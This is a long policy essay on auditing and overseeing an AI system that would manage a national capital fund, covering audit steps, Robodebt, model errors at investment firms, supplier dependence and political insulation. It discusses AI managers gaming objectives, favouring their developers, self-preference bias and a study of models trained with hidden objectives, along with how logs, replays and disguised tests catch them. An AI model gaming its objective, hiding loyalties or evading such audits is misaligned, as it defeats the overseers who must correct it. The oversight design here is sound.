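Audit offices in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a shared guide to auditing machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. They list questions for auditors and warn in it that developers tend to optimise a numerical score and neglect legality, transparency and fairness. According to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the guide draws on research, audits of conventional software and pilot audits of AI. The evidence behind the guide is thin because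 the auditors had few real cases. Britain's National Audit Office acknowledged in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not finding many examples of machine learning in public decisions.

Other frameworks are similar. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* asks whether an organisation has decided who owns a system and whether it reassesses the risks at fixed intervals. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from the American supreme audit institution, describes four principles:

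- Governance: the agency has processes to manage and oversee the system.
- Data: the data are reliable and representative.
- Performance: the results fit the programme's objectives.
- Monitoring: the system stays reliable and relevant over time.

All of these would help to audit an AI manager, but they are better at finding weak controls than poor judgment. For example, an auditor could use any of them to find out that too many people had the password, but would need other methods to find out that the AI manager was choosing poor directors.

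### Robodebt: a check that failed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an investigator can examine an unlawful system and still clear it. From 2015 the government used a program to find people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The program divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The program averages the annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, and so calculates that the person failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits. Anyone who couldn't prove otherwise got a demand for repayment.

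The arithmetic was correct, but social security law didn't allow officials to calculate income this way. Several checks should have stopped the scheme:

1. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law.
2. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the scheme. The proposal it read mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.
3. In early 2017, after public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme. In April the Ombudsman found that it complied with the law.

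The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains why the Ombudsman got this wrong. The Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. She left the 2014 advice out of the department's first reply, and a later reply falsely suggested that the scheme had changed since then. But a royal commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, concluded that the Ombudsman should have seriously considered getting independent legal advice.

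People outside the government exposed the scheme. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government kept using it. In 2019 people who had received demands took the government to the Federal Court. That September the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the scheme were unlawful, and the court ruled against the scheme later in the year. By then the government had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. The government agreed to an A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

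Much later, in 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that Wilson and another official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It didn't refer them for prosecution because it didn't have enough admissible evidence.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for a body with the power to audit automated decisions, a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information. Those overseeing a national capital fund would need such powers even more. Robodebt's victims knew something was wrong because they received a letter. If an AI manager appointed bad directors, the cost would be spread over every citizen, and probably nobody would lose enough to sue.

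### Faults hidden inside investment firms

At AXA Rosenberg, an American investment firm, one employee's discovery of a software error stayed hidden for months. The firm's software chose investments with little human involvement. One program estimated risks and passed them to an optimiser. Some estimates arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and in April 2007 two programmers made an error that left the decimals unconverted. A risk of 5 percent, written as 0.05, would then count as 0.05 percent.

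An employee noticed the error in June 2009 while comparing the risk program with a new version. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew to keep quiet and to delay the repair. In October he told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive found out in November from an employee who felt compelled to speak up. The firm told the SEC in March 2010, on the day the agency's examiners arrived, and told clients two weeks later, three years after the error began.

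The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million, which the firm repaid. The penalties totaled $27.5 million, including $2.5 million from Rosenberg, who also had to leave the industry. The SEC (2012) described the cases as its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

At Two Sigma, another quantitative firm, staff could change models without approval. According to the SEC, employees had recognised such weaknesses by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. Meanwhile, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it otherwise wouldn't have made. The firm repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

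Prosecutors later charged the employee, Jian Wu, with fraud. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, prosecutors allege that when Two Sigma discovered the scheme, Wu changed the models again to hide the earlier changes. An auditor who looked only at the current settings might have missed them.

### An audit step by step

An audit of an AI manager could combine the following steps. Explanations of individual decisions would help with some of them, but auditors shouldn't have to rely on what the AI manager says about itself.

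1. Fix the version. The fund keeps an exact copy of every model it uses, together with the prompts, settings and tools. If any of these changed on 3 May, the auditors treat the system before and after that date as two different managers.
2. Check that the log is complete. It should contain every document the AI manager read, every answer and order it produced, every failure, and every intervention by staff. It should be on a computer that the AI manager can add to but not edit. Auditors then compare the log with outside records. The bank that holds the fund's shares has its own list of trades, and companies have records of votes, so an action that appears only there is a warning.
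3. Replay past decisions. Auditors give the saved model the saved documents and see whether it decides the same way.
4. Run test portfolios. Auditors invent a fund with a known problem, such as crash insurance that looks riskless or a company that has forged its invoices, and see whether the AI manager finds it. They should change the tests often and make them look like ordinary work.
5. Recalculate risk and value. Auditors start from the list of holdings and use their own software and prices. Even well-run funds make mistakes here. In 2023 Norges Bank's Supervisory Council learned of a material breach of the oil fund's mandate, caused by an error in calculating the currency mix of its bond benchmark.
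6. Inspect every change. Auditors get a list of changes to the model, prompts, settings and limits, with the name of whoever approved each one. They run the same thousand cases before and after a change and look at the decisions that differ.
7. Compare the rules with the law. Lawyers from outside the fund read the AI manager's instructions and check that the fund has the power to do what they require.

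No single step would have been enough in the three cases above.

| Check | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the approved version | No, since that version contained the error | Yes | No |
| Independent recalculation | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, using payslips |
| Inspection of changes | Perhaps, if someone tested the new code | Yes | No |
| Comparison with the law | No | No | Yes |

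Auditors also have to decide how many decisions to examine. Suppose an AI manager casts 50,000 votes a year and games its objective in 250 of them. A random sample of about 600 votes has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 250, and a team that examined 20 votes a day could finish in six weeks. If only ten votes were bad, the sample would need about 13,000 votes for the same chance. Random samples are therefore good for finding common faults, but to find rare ones auditors should also examine the largest decisions, those made just after a change, and those that benefit the AI's developer. Both methods depend on auditors being able to recognise a bad vote when they examine it.

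### When a replay gives a different answer

A replay can fail even if nobody has done anything wrong. The simplest reason is that the developer has retired the old model, so the fund would need a contract that lets it keep old versions.

Many language models also choose their words partly at random. Developers can turn this off, but small differences may remain because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a model does billions of such sums, and a busy server may do them in a different order from a quiet one. Occasionally this changes a word, which then changes the rest of the text.

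Replay is also harder when the AI manager looks things up. In the original run, it might have searched for a company's debts and read an article about its pension scheme. In the replay, it might phrase the search differently and request an article that nobody saved. Auditors can reduce this problem by replaying one step at a time, starting each step from the logged record rather than from the replay's previous output.

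Replaying a decision can be informative even when the results vary. Suppose the AI manager voted to replace a board, and it votes the same way in 17 of 20 replays. The original vote is believable, but the directors' jobs depended partly on chance, and a person should probably decide such close cases. If the manager instead votes to keep the board in all 20 replays, the record is likely missing something, because a system with even a 14 percent chance of voting to replace the board would do so at least once in 20 replays about 95 percent of the time.

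A successful replay proves less than it seems to. AXA Rosenberg's software would have reproduced its bad portfolios perfectly for two years.

### AI auditors

An AI auditor could read 50,000 votes a year, which is more than people can. It could compare each decision with the mandate, check figures against company accounts and pass suspicious cases to human auditors. The main danger is that it would make the same mistakes as the AI manager.

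If the manager gets 500 votes wrong, an AI auditor that misses 10 percent of errors leaves 50 undetected. An auditor that is built on the same model as the manager and accepts the same bad arguments might miss 60 percent and leave 300 undetected, but its report would look equally thorough.

Auditing an AI manager with a different developer's model helps, but perhaps not by much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The study used test questions rather than investment decisions, but different developers' models learn from much of the same text, so they probably make similar investment errors too.

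Auditors can measure some of what an AI auditor misses by planting errors in the decision log. If they plant 100 faulty decisions and the AI finds 70, it probably misses about 30 percent of similar faults. People should write the planted errors, since an AI might produce only the kinds that other AIs detect.

If two auditors check the same sample separately, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose a human team finds 40 errors, an AI auditor finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The AI found half of the human team's errors, so it probably found about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 100. Together they found 70, so both missed about 30. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true number is higher. Human auditors trained in ordinary accounting would tend to miss different errors than an AI, which is a good reason to keep them even if they are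 slower and less accurate.

### What citizens can see

Publishing the fund's records would let journalists, academics and rival investors check its work free of charge. The Robodebt commission recommended making algorithms and business rules available to independent experts. It also recommended that tribunals publish important first-instance decisions on social security. Had they done so during Robodebt, it would have been easier to see that the government kept losing cases on the same argument.

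But some secrecy saves money. Suppose a fund plans to buy 10 million shares at $50. If others find out and buy first, the price might rise to $52, and the fund would pay an extra $20 million. The fund also shouldn't reveal the most it would pay for a private company, or the test cases that auditors will use next year.

Managers can stretch the argument for secrecy to cover information that is merely embarrassing. Norway's freedom of information law requires a balance between public access and Norges Bank's "business affairs", and the Supervisory Council has asked the bank to explain how it interprets that term. An AI manager's prompts could easily count as business affairs, although they would partly determine who runs the country's companies.

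Delayed publication is a reasonable compromise if the law sets the delays. A national capital fund might follow a schedule like this:

| Information | When the fund publishes it |
|---|---|
| Mandate, voting rules and audit reports | Immediately |
| Planned votes | At least five days before the meeting, as Norway's oil fund does |
| Trades | When the fund has finished buying or selling, or after three months at most |
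| Serious errors | To auditors at once, and to the public within 30 days |
| Auditors' test cases | When auditors stop using them |

Without the three-month limit, a sale that took decades could stay secret until it ended. Publishing early would also cost the fund less than it would cost an ordinary fund, because other investors can't profit from knowing its votes the way they can from knowing its trades.

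Delaying publication of the log gives the fund time to rewrite it, but the fund can prove that it hasn't. Every evening it could run the day's log through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the log produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the log. The fund would publish the string that night and the log three months later. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and check the result against the published string. This would expose later changes to the log, but not decisions that the fund had never recorded in it. To find those, auditors would still have to compare the log with other people's records.

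## Dependence on private suppliers of models and risk software

Auditors can replay an AI manager's decisions only if the developer lets the fund keep the version of the model that made them, so even public audit depends partly on a private company. The fund would also need such companies for its daily work, and any of them could go bankrupt, change its product or receive an order from its own government.

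### Four layers

An investment fund buys data, such as prices and company accounts, and risk software that turns the data into estimates of possible losses. A fund with an AI manager also needs a model to read documents and make decisions. Most funds rent the computing power for all of this from cloud companies.

| Layer | If the supplier withdraws it | If the supplier changes it | If it is wrong |
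|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The fund can't value its holdings | New figures don't match old ones | The other layers repeat the error |
| Risk software | Nobody can check the risk limits | Measured risk jumps, though the holdings are the same | The fund takes more risk than its mandate allows |
| AI model | Decisions wait for people or a backup | The same file leads to a different decision | The fund gets bad decisions with persuasive reasons |
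| Computing | The software and the model stop | Costs rise, or replays give different answers | Occasional errors appear that are hard to trace |

The layers also depend on one another. In December 2025, Amazon's *BlackRock partners with AWS to deliver Aladdin on secure scalable cloud infrastructure* (2025) announced that clients of Aladdin, a widely used risk system, could run it on Amazon's cloud. A fund that hires two suppliers as a safeguard may find that both rent computers from the same company. Faults also add up across layers. If each layer works 99.9 percent of the time, it is down for about nine hours a year. An AI manager that needs all four layers would be down for about 35 hours a year, assuming the failures don't overlap.

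A national capital fund could usually stop trading for 35 hours without much harm, because it would trade little. But shareholder votes have deadlines, and if a majority owner misses one, the other shareholders decide.

### Aladdin

Aladdin is investment software owned by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. It began as a ledger for bond portfolios soon after BlackRock was founded in 1988, and BlackRock has sold it to other investors since 2000. BlackRock and its clients use it to track their holdings, trade, and estimate how much they could lose if, for example, interest rates rose. BlackRock's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) lists $2.0 billion in revenue from technology and subscriptions, about 8 percent of the company's total. Most of that technology and subscription revenue came from Aladdin.

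The amount of money Aladdin covers is hard to establish. BlackRock last published a total, $20 trillion, in 2017. *BlackRock's black box* (Henderson and Walker, 2020), a Financial Times investigation, counted $21.6 trillion from a third of Aladdin's 240 clients. Wikipedia's *Aladdin (BlackRock)* gives about $25 trillion for late 2025, which looks low next to the 2020 count. BlackRock argues that totals don't reflect how clients use the system. This is a reasonable objection, because a client that only wants a second opinion on risk depends on Aladdin much less than one that also trades through it.

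Some public investors use Aladdin, BlackRock's risk software. Henderson and Walker name Japan's government pension fund, which then had $1.5 trillion, and BlackRock lists pension funds and official institutions among its technology clients. The pension fund for Los Angeles County employees declined Aladdin's risk tools in 2020, partly because it feared "groupthink".

Investors who rely on the same risk software may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten funds use the same software, and each holds $100 billion of risky bonds and is at its risk limit of 8 percent. The supplier then corrects an error that had made the bonds look too safe. Measured risk rises to 10 percent, so each fund has to sell a fifth of its bonds, and together they try to sell $200 billion. If only one fund had used that software, the correction would have led to sales of $20 billion.

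BlackRock's chief operating officer, Rob Goldstein, told the Financial Times that Aladdin supports portfolio managers rather than replacing them, and that clients can choose rival systems. Jody Kochansky, who led the Aladdin product group, said in an earlier interview (reprinted in dpn's *BlackRock bets on Aladdin as genie of growth*) that every client has its own risk department that examines the model and adds its views.

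These are reasonable answers for a client with a strong risk department. They would be weaker for a fund whose AI manager acted on Aladdin's figures, particularly if the fund no longer had staff who could dispute them. The fund would also bear the cost of mistakes. The small print of BlackRock's *Aladdin Client Forum* gives users "sole responsibility and liability" for decisions based on Aladdin's calculations.

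Suppliers of risk software do compete, but switching between them is slow. Henderson and Walker report that moving on or off BlackRock's Aladdin can take years, and that one client took three years to adopt it. By 2020, the only big client that had publicly left was the Italian firm Pioneer. It left after the French asset manager Amundi bought it, and Amundi's chief executive said he didn't want to depend on a competitor.

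BlackRock has conflicts of interest as the supplier of the risk software Aladdin. It competes with many of Aladdin's clients and is a leading shareholder in others, and it has offered discounts to institutions that buy both Aladdin and its funds. Rivals suspect that its influence as a shareholder helps it win customers, which BlackRock denies. InvestmentNews' *BlackRock expands risk analytics tool to wealth managers overseeing billions in assets* notes that when the version for financial advisers finds a gap in a portfolio, BlackRock is well placed to sell a fund that fills it. A think-tank proposed separating Aladdin from the rest of the company, according to the Financial Times' *BlackRock should split off its Aladdin tech platform, says think-tank*.

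Two further problems would matter more to a national capital fund because it would own many unlisted companies. First, the fund could buy both its software and its data from one company, leaving nobody independent to notice an error in the data. BlackRock already sold software for managing private investments when it bought Preqin, which supplies data on them, for about $3.2 billion in March 2025. Second, BlackRock says its technology fees may depend on the value of a client's positions. A supplier paid that way earns more when its software values private companies more highly, so the fund should insist on a flat fee.

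### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 a White House order set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

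According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison had a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. His published log (Willison, 2026) shows a normal answer at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59 recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

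The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited slightly longer, according to *Fable's return and fallout* (2026).

No public fund appears to have reported losing access. Norway's oil fund was the most obvious one at risk, because about half the staff at its manager, NBIM, build their own tools with Claude. But Reuters described those tools in March, before Anthropic had announced either model, so they must have run on older versions of Claude, which stayed available. Any staff who had switched to the newer models by June could have switched back, with some loss of quality and perhaps some broken tools. Kazakhstan's SKAI uses a different model on a computer inside the country.

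A national capital fund with an AI manager built on Fable 5 would have been disrupted much more. If 30,000 of the fund's 50,000 annual votes fell between April and June, nineteen days without the model in that period would affect about 6,300 of them. A committee that examined 20 votes every working day would get through about 260 in that time. The fund could have a standing rule for such gaps, such as voting to keep the current directors. But if companies knew the rule, some might hurry their most controversial proposals to a vote during an outage.

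The government may have had good reason to act, because it was worried about a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. A fund wouldn't want an AI manager that attackers could easily manipulate either. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed the case, the government had not published its order, which made it difficult for anyone to plan for the next one. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model. A source in the technology industry told Axios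 that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI.

A supplier can change which model answers a fund's requests, and this is harder to notice than an outage. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5, on its return, would hand some routine work, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained of worse performance. A fund might go for months without realising that a different model was managing its money. It could find out sooner by rerunning some of the auditors' old cases every morning.

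### What local hosting solves

If the fund has its own copy of a model and runs it on Al Farabium, SKAI's supercomputer, a foreign developer can't switch the model off, suddenly change it or read the board's papers.

Local hosting still depends on foreign chips. Samruk-Kazyna doesn't say who made the chips in Al Farabium, but most AI supercomputers use chips from the American company Nvidia, and the US government restricts exports of the best ones. But a ban on new chips would be much easier to cope with than the order of 12 June, because the installed chips would keep working for years, giving the fund time to find others.

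Al Farabium is also a single point of failure. KEGOC, the national grid company, uses it to model the power system, and the national uranium company and local start-ups use it for their own work. A long breakdown could therefore affect the fund's board and several of its largest companies at once. The computer's location also has no effect on the quality of the model's advice.

### The developer's interest in the fund's decisions

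Owning shares in a supplier is normal for a large fund. Anthropic, already valued at more than $900 billion, was seeking a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). If NBIM bought its usual 1.5 percent at that value, it would own about $13.5 billion of its supplier. This would hardly create a conflict of interest, because the stake would be too small for NBIM to decide Anthropic's future.

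A national capital fund might own the developer of its AI manager, the developer's rivals and most of their customers. The AI manager would then influence which of these companies got money, data centres and contracts.

The fund's overall return might not show that its AI manager is favouring the manager's own developer. Suppose the fund owns 95 percent of every company, and the AI manager gets 4,000 of them to buy the developer's model for $10 million a year more than an equally good rival would charge. This moves $40 billion a year from the customers to the developer. The fund loses $38 billion on the customers and gains $38 billion on the developer, so its profit is unchanged. But the developer's private shareholders, probably including its founders and staff, gain $2 billion a year at the expense of the customers' private shareholders.

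There is some evidence that models favour their makers. *DarkBench*, by Esben Kran and colleagues (2025), tested models from five companies with prompts designed to elicit manipulative behaviour, including bias towards the developer's own products. It concludes that some of the companies designed their models to favour them. A model's answers can't prove that, since the bias might also come from its training data, but it would be the same problem for a fund either way.

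A second kind of bias is a model's preference for its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models grading summaries of news articles tended to give higher scores to their own. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, this preference grew stronger. A founder who used the AI manager's own model to write a funding application might therefore have an advantage over a rival with an equally good business.

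Neither experiment involved real investment decisions. The paired proposals suggested earlier for detecting conflicts of interest would test for bias more directly. If bias raised the approval rate from 50 to 55 percent, about 1,600 pairs would give the fund roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An AI system could work through them in a day.

Such tests might miss a concealed loyalty, where someone has trained a model to serve a particular person, company or government in some situations and to behave normally in the rest. In a related study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored it, then asked four teams to find that aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions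 as an ordinary customer would, failed. A fund that rents its AI manager would be in much the same position as the fourth team unless its contract gave independent investigators more access.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Helps with | Doesn't help with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company's bankruptcy or price rise | Orders or errors that affect them all | Paying for and testing two systems |
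| Open-weight model | Withdrawal and unannounced changes | Faults already in the model | Somewhat weaker models, plus computers and staff |
| Public model | A private developer's interests | The government's own interests | Probably billions of dollars, again and again |
| Escrow | A supplier's bankruptcy | A government ban on releasing the model | Fees, and developers may refuse |
| Exit tests | Backups that exist only on paper | Failures nobody thought to rehearse | A period of weaker decisions |
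| Rules on critical suppliers | Careless contracts and unnoticed dependence | Foreign governments' orders | Compliance work |

A second supplier helps less than it seems to if both can fail for the same reason. If each is unavailable 2 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down 0.04 percent of the time. But if half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same cloud company or government, both will be down about 1 percent of the time. For a fund outside the United States, two American developers would give little protection against another order like June's.

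With an open-weight model, the fund would have a copy that nobody could withdraw. The best open-weight models usually trail the leading closed models by some months, but this lag matters less for a backup, which only has to be good enough to vote sensibly for a few weeks. Many of the best ones also come from Chinese companies, which some governments wouldn't accept. Running a backup might cost $500 million a year, including computers and specialists, or 0.0025 percent of the assets of a $20 trillion fund.

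A public model would cost far more than a private one, because the state would have to train new versions constantly to keep up. It would remove the private developer's interest in the fund's choices, but the officials who supervised the training would gain influence over every company in the fund.

Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the supplier's software and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing the service. This works fairly well for ordinary programs, but a leading AI model also needs thousands of chips and people who know how to run it. A fund without those couldn't use the copy. Developers would also hesitate to hand over a copy, since a thief could steal their most valuable asset from the third party.

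Exit tests show whether any of these backups work. Once a year, the fund would turn off its main AI manager for a week without warning staff and rely on the replacement. If the replacement's annual return were one percentage point lower, the week would cost a $2 trillion fund about $385 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because few of the fund's investments would change in a week. Risk software is harder to replace, because a move to Aladdin can take three years. The fund should at least keep its own up-to-date list of holdings and a simple second risk model.

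Norges Bank Investment Management runs on cloud-based infrastructure, and its plans for recovering from disruption include managing "third-party dependencies". Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) records that Norway's finance ministry has asked the central bank for scenarios of how geopolitical risk could affect the fund's investments. One such scenario could cover how the fund would operate if it lost its American cloud and AI suppliers in the same week.

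The EU has turned some of these precautions into law. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, fund managers and many workplace pension funds since January 2025. These institutions must keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider whether they depend too heavily on any of them, and maintain tested exit plans for important services. Their contracts must let them inspect those suppliers and end the arrangement in an orderly way.

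DORA also lets EU regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. Regulators listed the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and the data company Bloomberg, but not BlackRock, Anthropic or OpenAI. If a listed supplier refuses to cooperate, regulators can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day, for up to six months. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is about $1.4 million a day and $250 million in total, or 0.5 percent of that revenue.

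The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) doesn't cover central banks or sovereign wealth funds, so a national capital fund would need its own version. It would also need a rule that DORA lacks, because DORA assumes that a customer doesn't control its suppliers. An AI manager that voted the fund's shares could choose the directors of both its own developer and the rival meant to replace it, so the two suppliers would not be independent in practice. A legislature could prevent this by requiring people, not the AI manager, to cast the fund's votes in every company that develops AI models or supplies the fund.

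## Political insulation and the power to correct the manager

If people have to cast some of the fund's votes, or overrule an AI manager that casts the others badly, somebody has to choose those people. Elected politicians have the best claim to that power because they answer to the citizens who own the fund. But they also have reasons to misuse it, for example to keep a failing factory open until after an election. Many public funds therefore have insulation rules, which keep politicians from directing individual investments. Strong rules of this kind would also make an AI manager harder to correct.

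### How politicians invest

The best evidence for insulation comes from American pension funds for public employees. Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2016), in *Political Representation and Governance*, studied these funds' investments in private equity, which are mostly stakes in companies that don't trade on an exchange. The sample covers 212 funds and thousands of investments made from 1990 to 2011, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The more seats state officials and their appointees held on a fund's board, the worse these investments did. Boards with more of these members chose weaker types of private equity and weaker investments within each type.

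The officials had a relatively strong financial education, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. Their investments did worse where the finance industry had given more in political contributions, which suggests political favours. Board members elected by ordinary workers also did poorly because they had less financial experience, but the margin was smaller. Laws had often fixed the number of officials on the boards decades earlier, so bad returns probably weren't the reason they were there. States that reserve many seats for officials may still differ from others in ways the study missed.

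Sovereign wealth funds show a similar pattern. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) found that funds with politicians involved were much more likely to invest at home. They also bought into industries whose shares were expensive relative to profits, and valuations in those industries fell over the next year. Funds that used outside managers bought into cheaper industries, where valuations then rose. One year is a short test, though, and a government may accept a lower return at home in exchange for jobs. Other research has mostly found that sovereign funds invest much as private ones do.

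An AI manager could make political interference easier. A minister who wants a human-run fund to rescue a company has to persuade staff who might refuse, resign or call a journalist. With an AI manager, adding a sentence to the prompt might be enough. Political insulation would therefore have to cover the prompts, training and choice of developer as well as the investments.

### Why governments tie their own hands

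Central banks are the usual model for political insulation. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can do worse when it is free to choose the best policy at every moment. They called this problem time inconsistency, because a government may later have good reason to break a promise it was sensible to make.

In a simple version, unexpected inflation boosts employment, but inflation is also harmful in itself. Suppose the government's benefit is 4(*π* − *πᵉ*) − ½*π*², where *π* is inflation and *πᵉ* is what people expected. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing 4 percent. People can work this out, so they expect 4 percent, nobody is surprised, and the government ends up with −8. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, it would get 0. An independent central bank with an inflation target is a way to make such a commitment believable.

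Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear effect on growth or unemployment. This correlation may exaggerate the effect of independence. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent central bank.

A national capital fund would also have trouble making credible promises. Suppose a founder can build a battery plant for 100 and earn 130 if the fund sticks to the agreed price. Once the plant is built, a government facing an election could force the price down, which would give customers 50 and leave the founder with 80. A founder who foresees this won't build the plant. An AI manager might keep such promises better than a politician because it never stands for election, but only if the government can't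 rewrite its instructions whenever it likes. Overseers still need some power to rewrite them in case the manager is wrong.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions under which a democracy may give power to people whom voters can't remove. The table applies the main conditions to a central bank and to an AI manager of a national capital fund.

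| Condition | Central bank | AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state a clear goal | Yes, an inflation target | Only partly, since any objective leaves something out |
| Public preferences are stable, and governments struggle to keep their promises | Mostly | Promises are a problem, but preferences about jobs, prices and pollution change |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Unproven, with few outsiders able to judge |
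| The job involves no big choices about values, or about who gets money or political power | Mostly, though interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently | No |
| Legislators can oversee the work | Yes | Only with a lot of independent help |
| Public esteem gives the decision-makers a reason to keep to their mandate | Yes | Only if training has produced something similar |

An AI manager clearly fails the condition about big choices, because it would influence which towns get factories and who runs most companies. A committee of human experts with the same job would fail it too, so Tucker's test is partly an objection to insulating anyone who runs most of an economy. An AI manager would come closer to passing if the legislature itself made the choices about values and distribution and delegated narrower work, such as trading.

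### Norway suspends its exclusion rules

For about 20 years, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies Norway's oil fund should exclude, for example because they made nuclear weapons or contributed to human rights abuses. Norges Bank made the final decision. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel used in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the sale.

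Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, called for a review of the rules on 23 October 2025. Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments* reports that the government proposed a pause in exclusions on 4 November and parliament approved it the same day. The vote was 85 to 17 in a parliament of 169, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). Three days later the government issued temporary rules and appointed a commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank. The commission reported on 15 October 2026.

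The details of the temporary rules below come from the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). The details of the commission's proposals come from NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) and Tollersrud's *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (2026).

| | Before the pause | Temporary rules | Commission's proposal |
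|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Ethics | Recommends excluding companies or putting them under observation | Tells Norges Bank which companies to follow up | Assesses the risk of serious breaches but doesn't recommend a measure |
| Norges Bank | Decides whether to exclude | Makes no exclusion decisions, but can talk to companies, vote and sell within its mandate | Chooses the measure, normally trying to influence the company first |
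| What the public sees | The Council's advice and the bank's decisions | No new exclusions | Exclusions and the reasons for them, but not the Council's advice |

The commission would also let the fund buy shares in companies from allied nuclear powers that produce nuclear weapons. Tveitdal (2026) writes in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that financial concerns could outweigh ethical ones in some cases.

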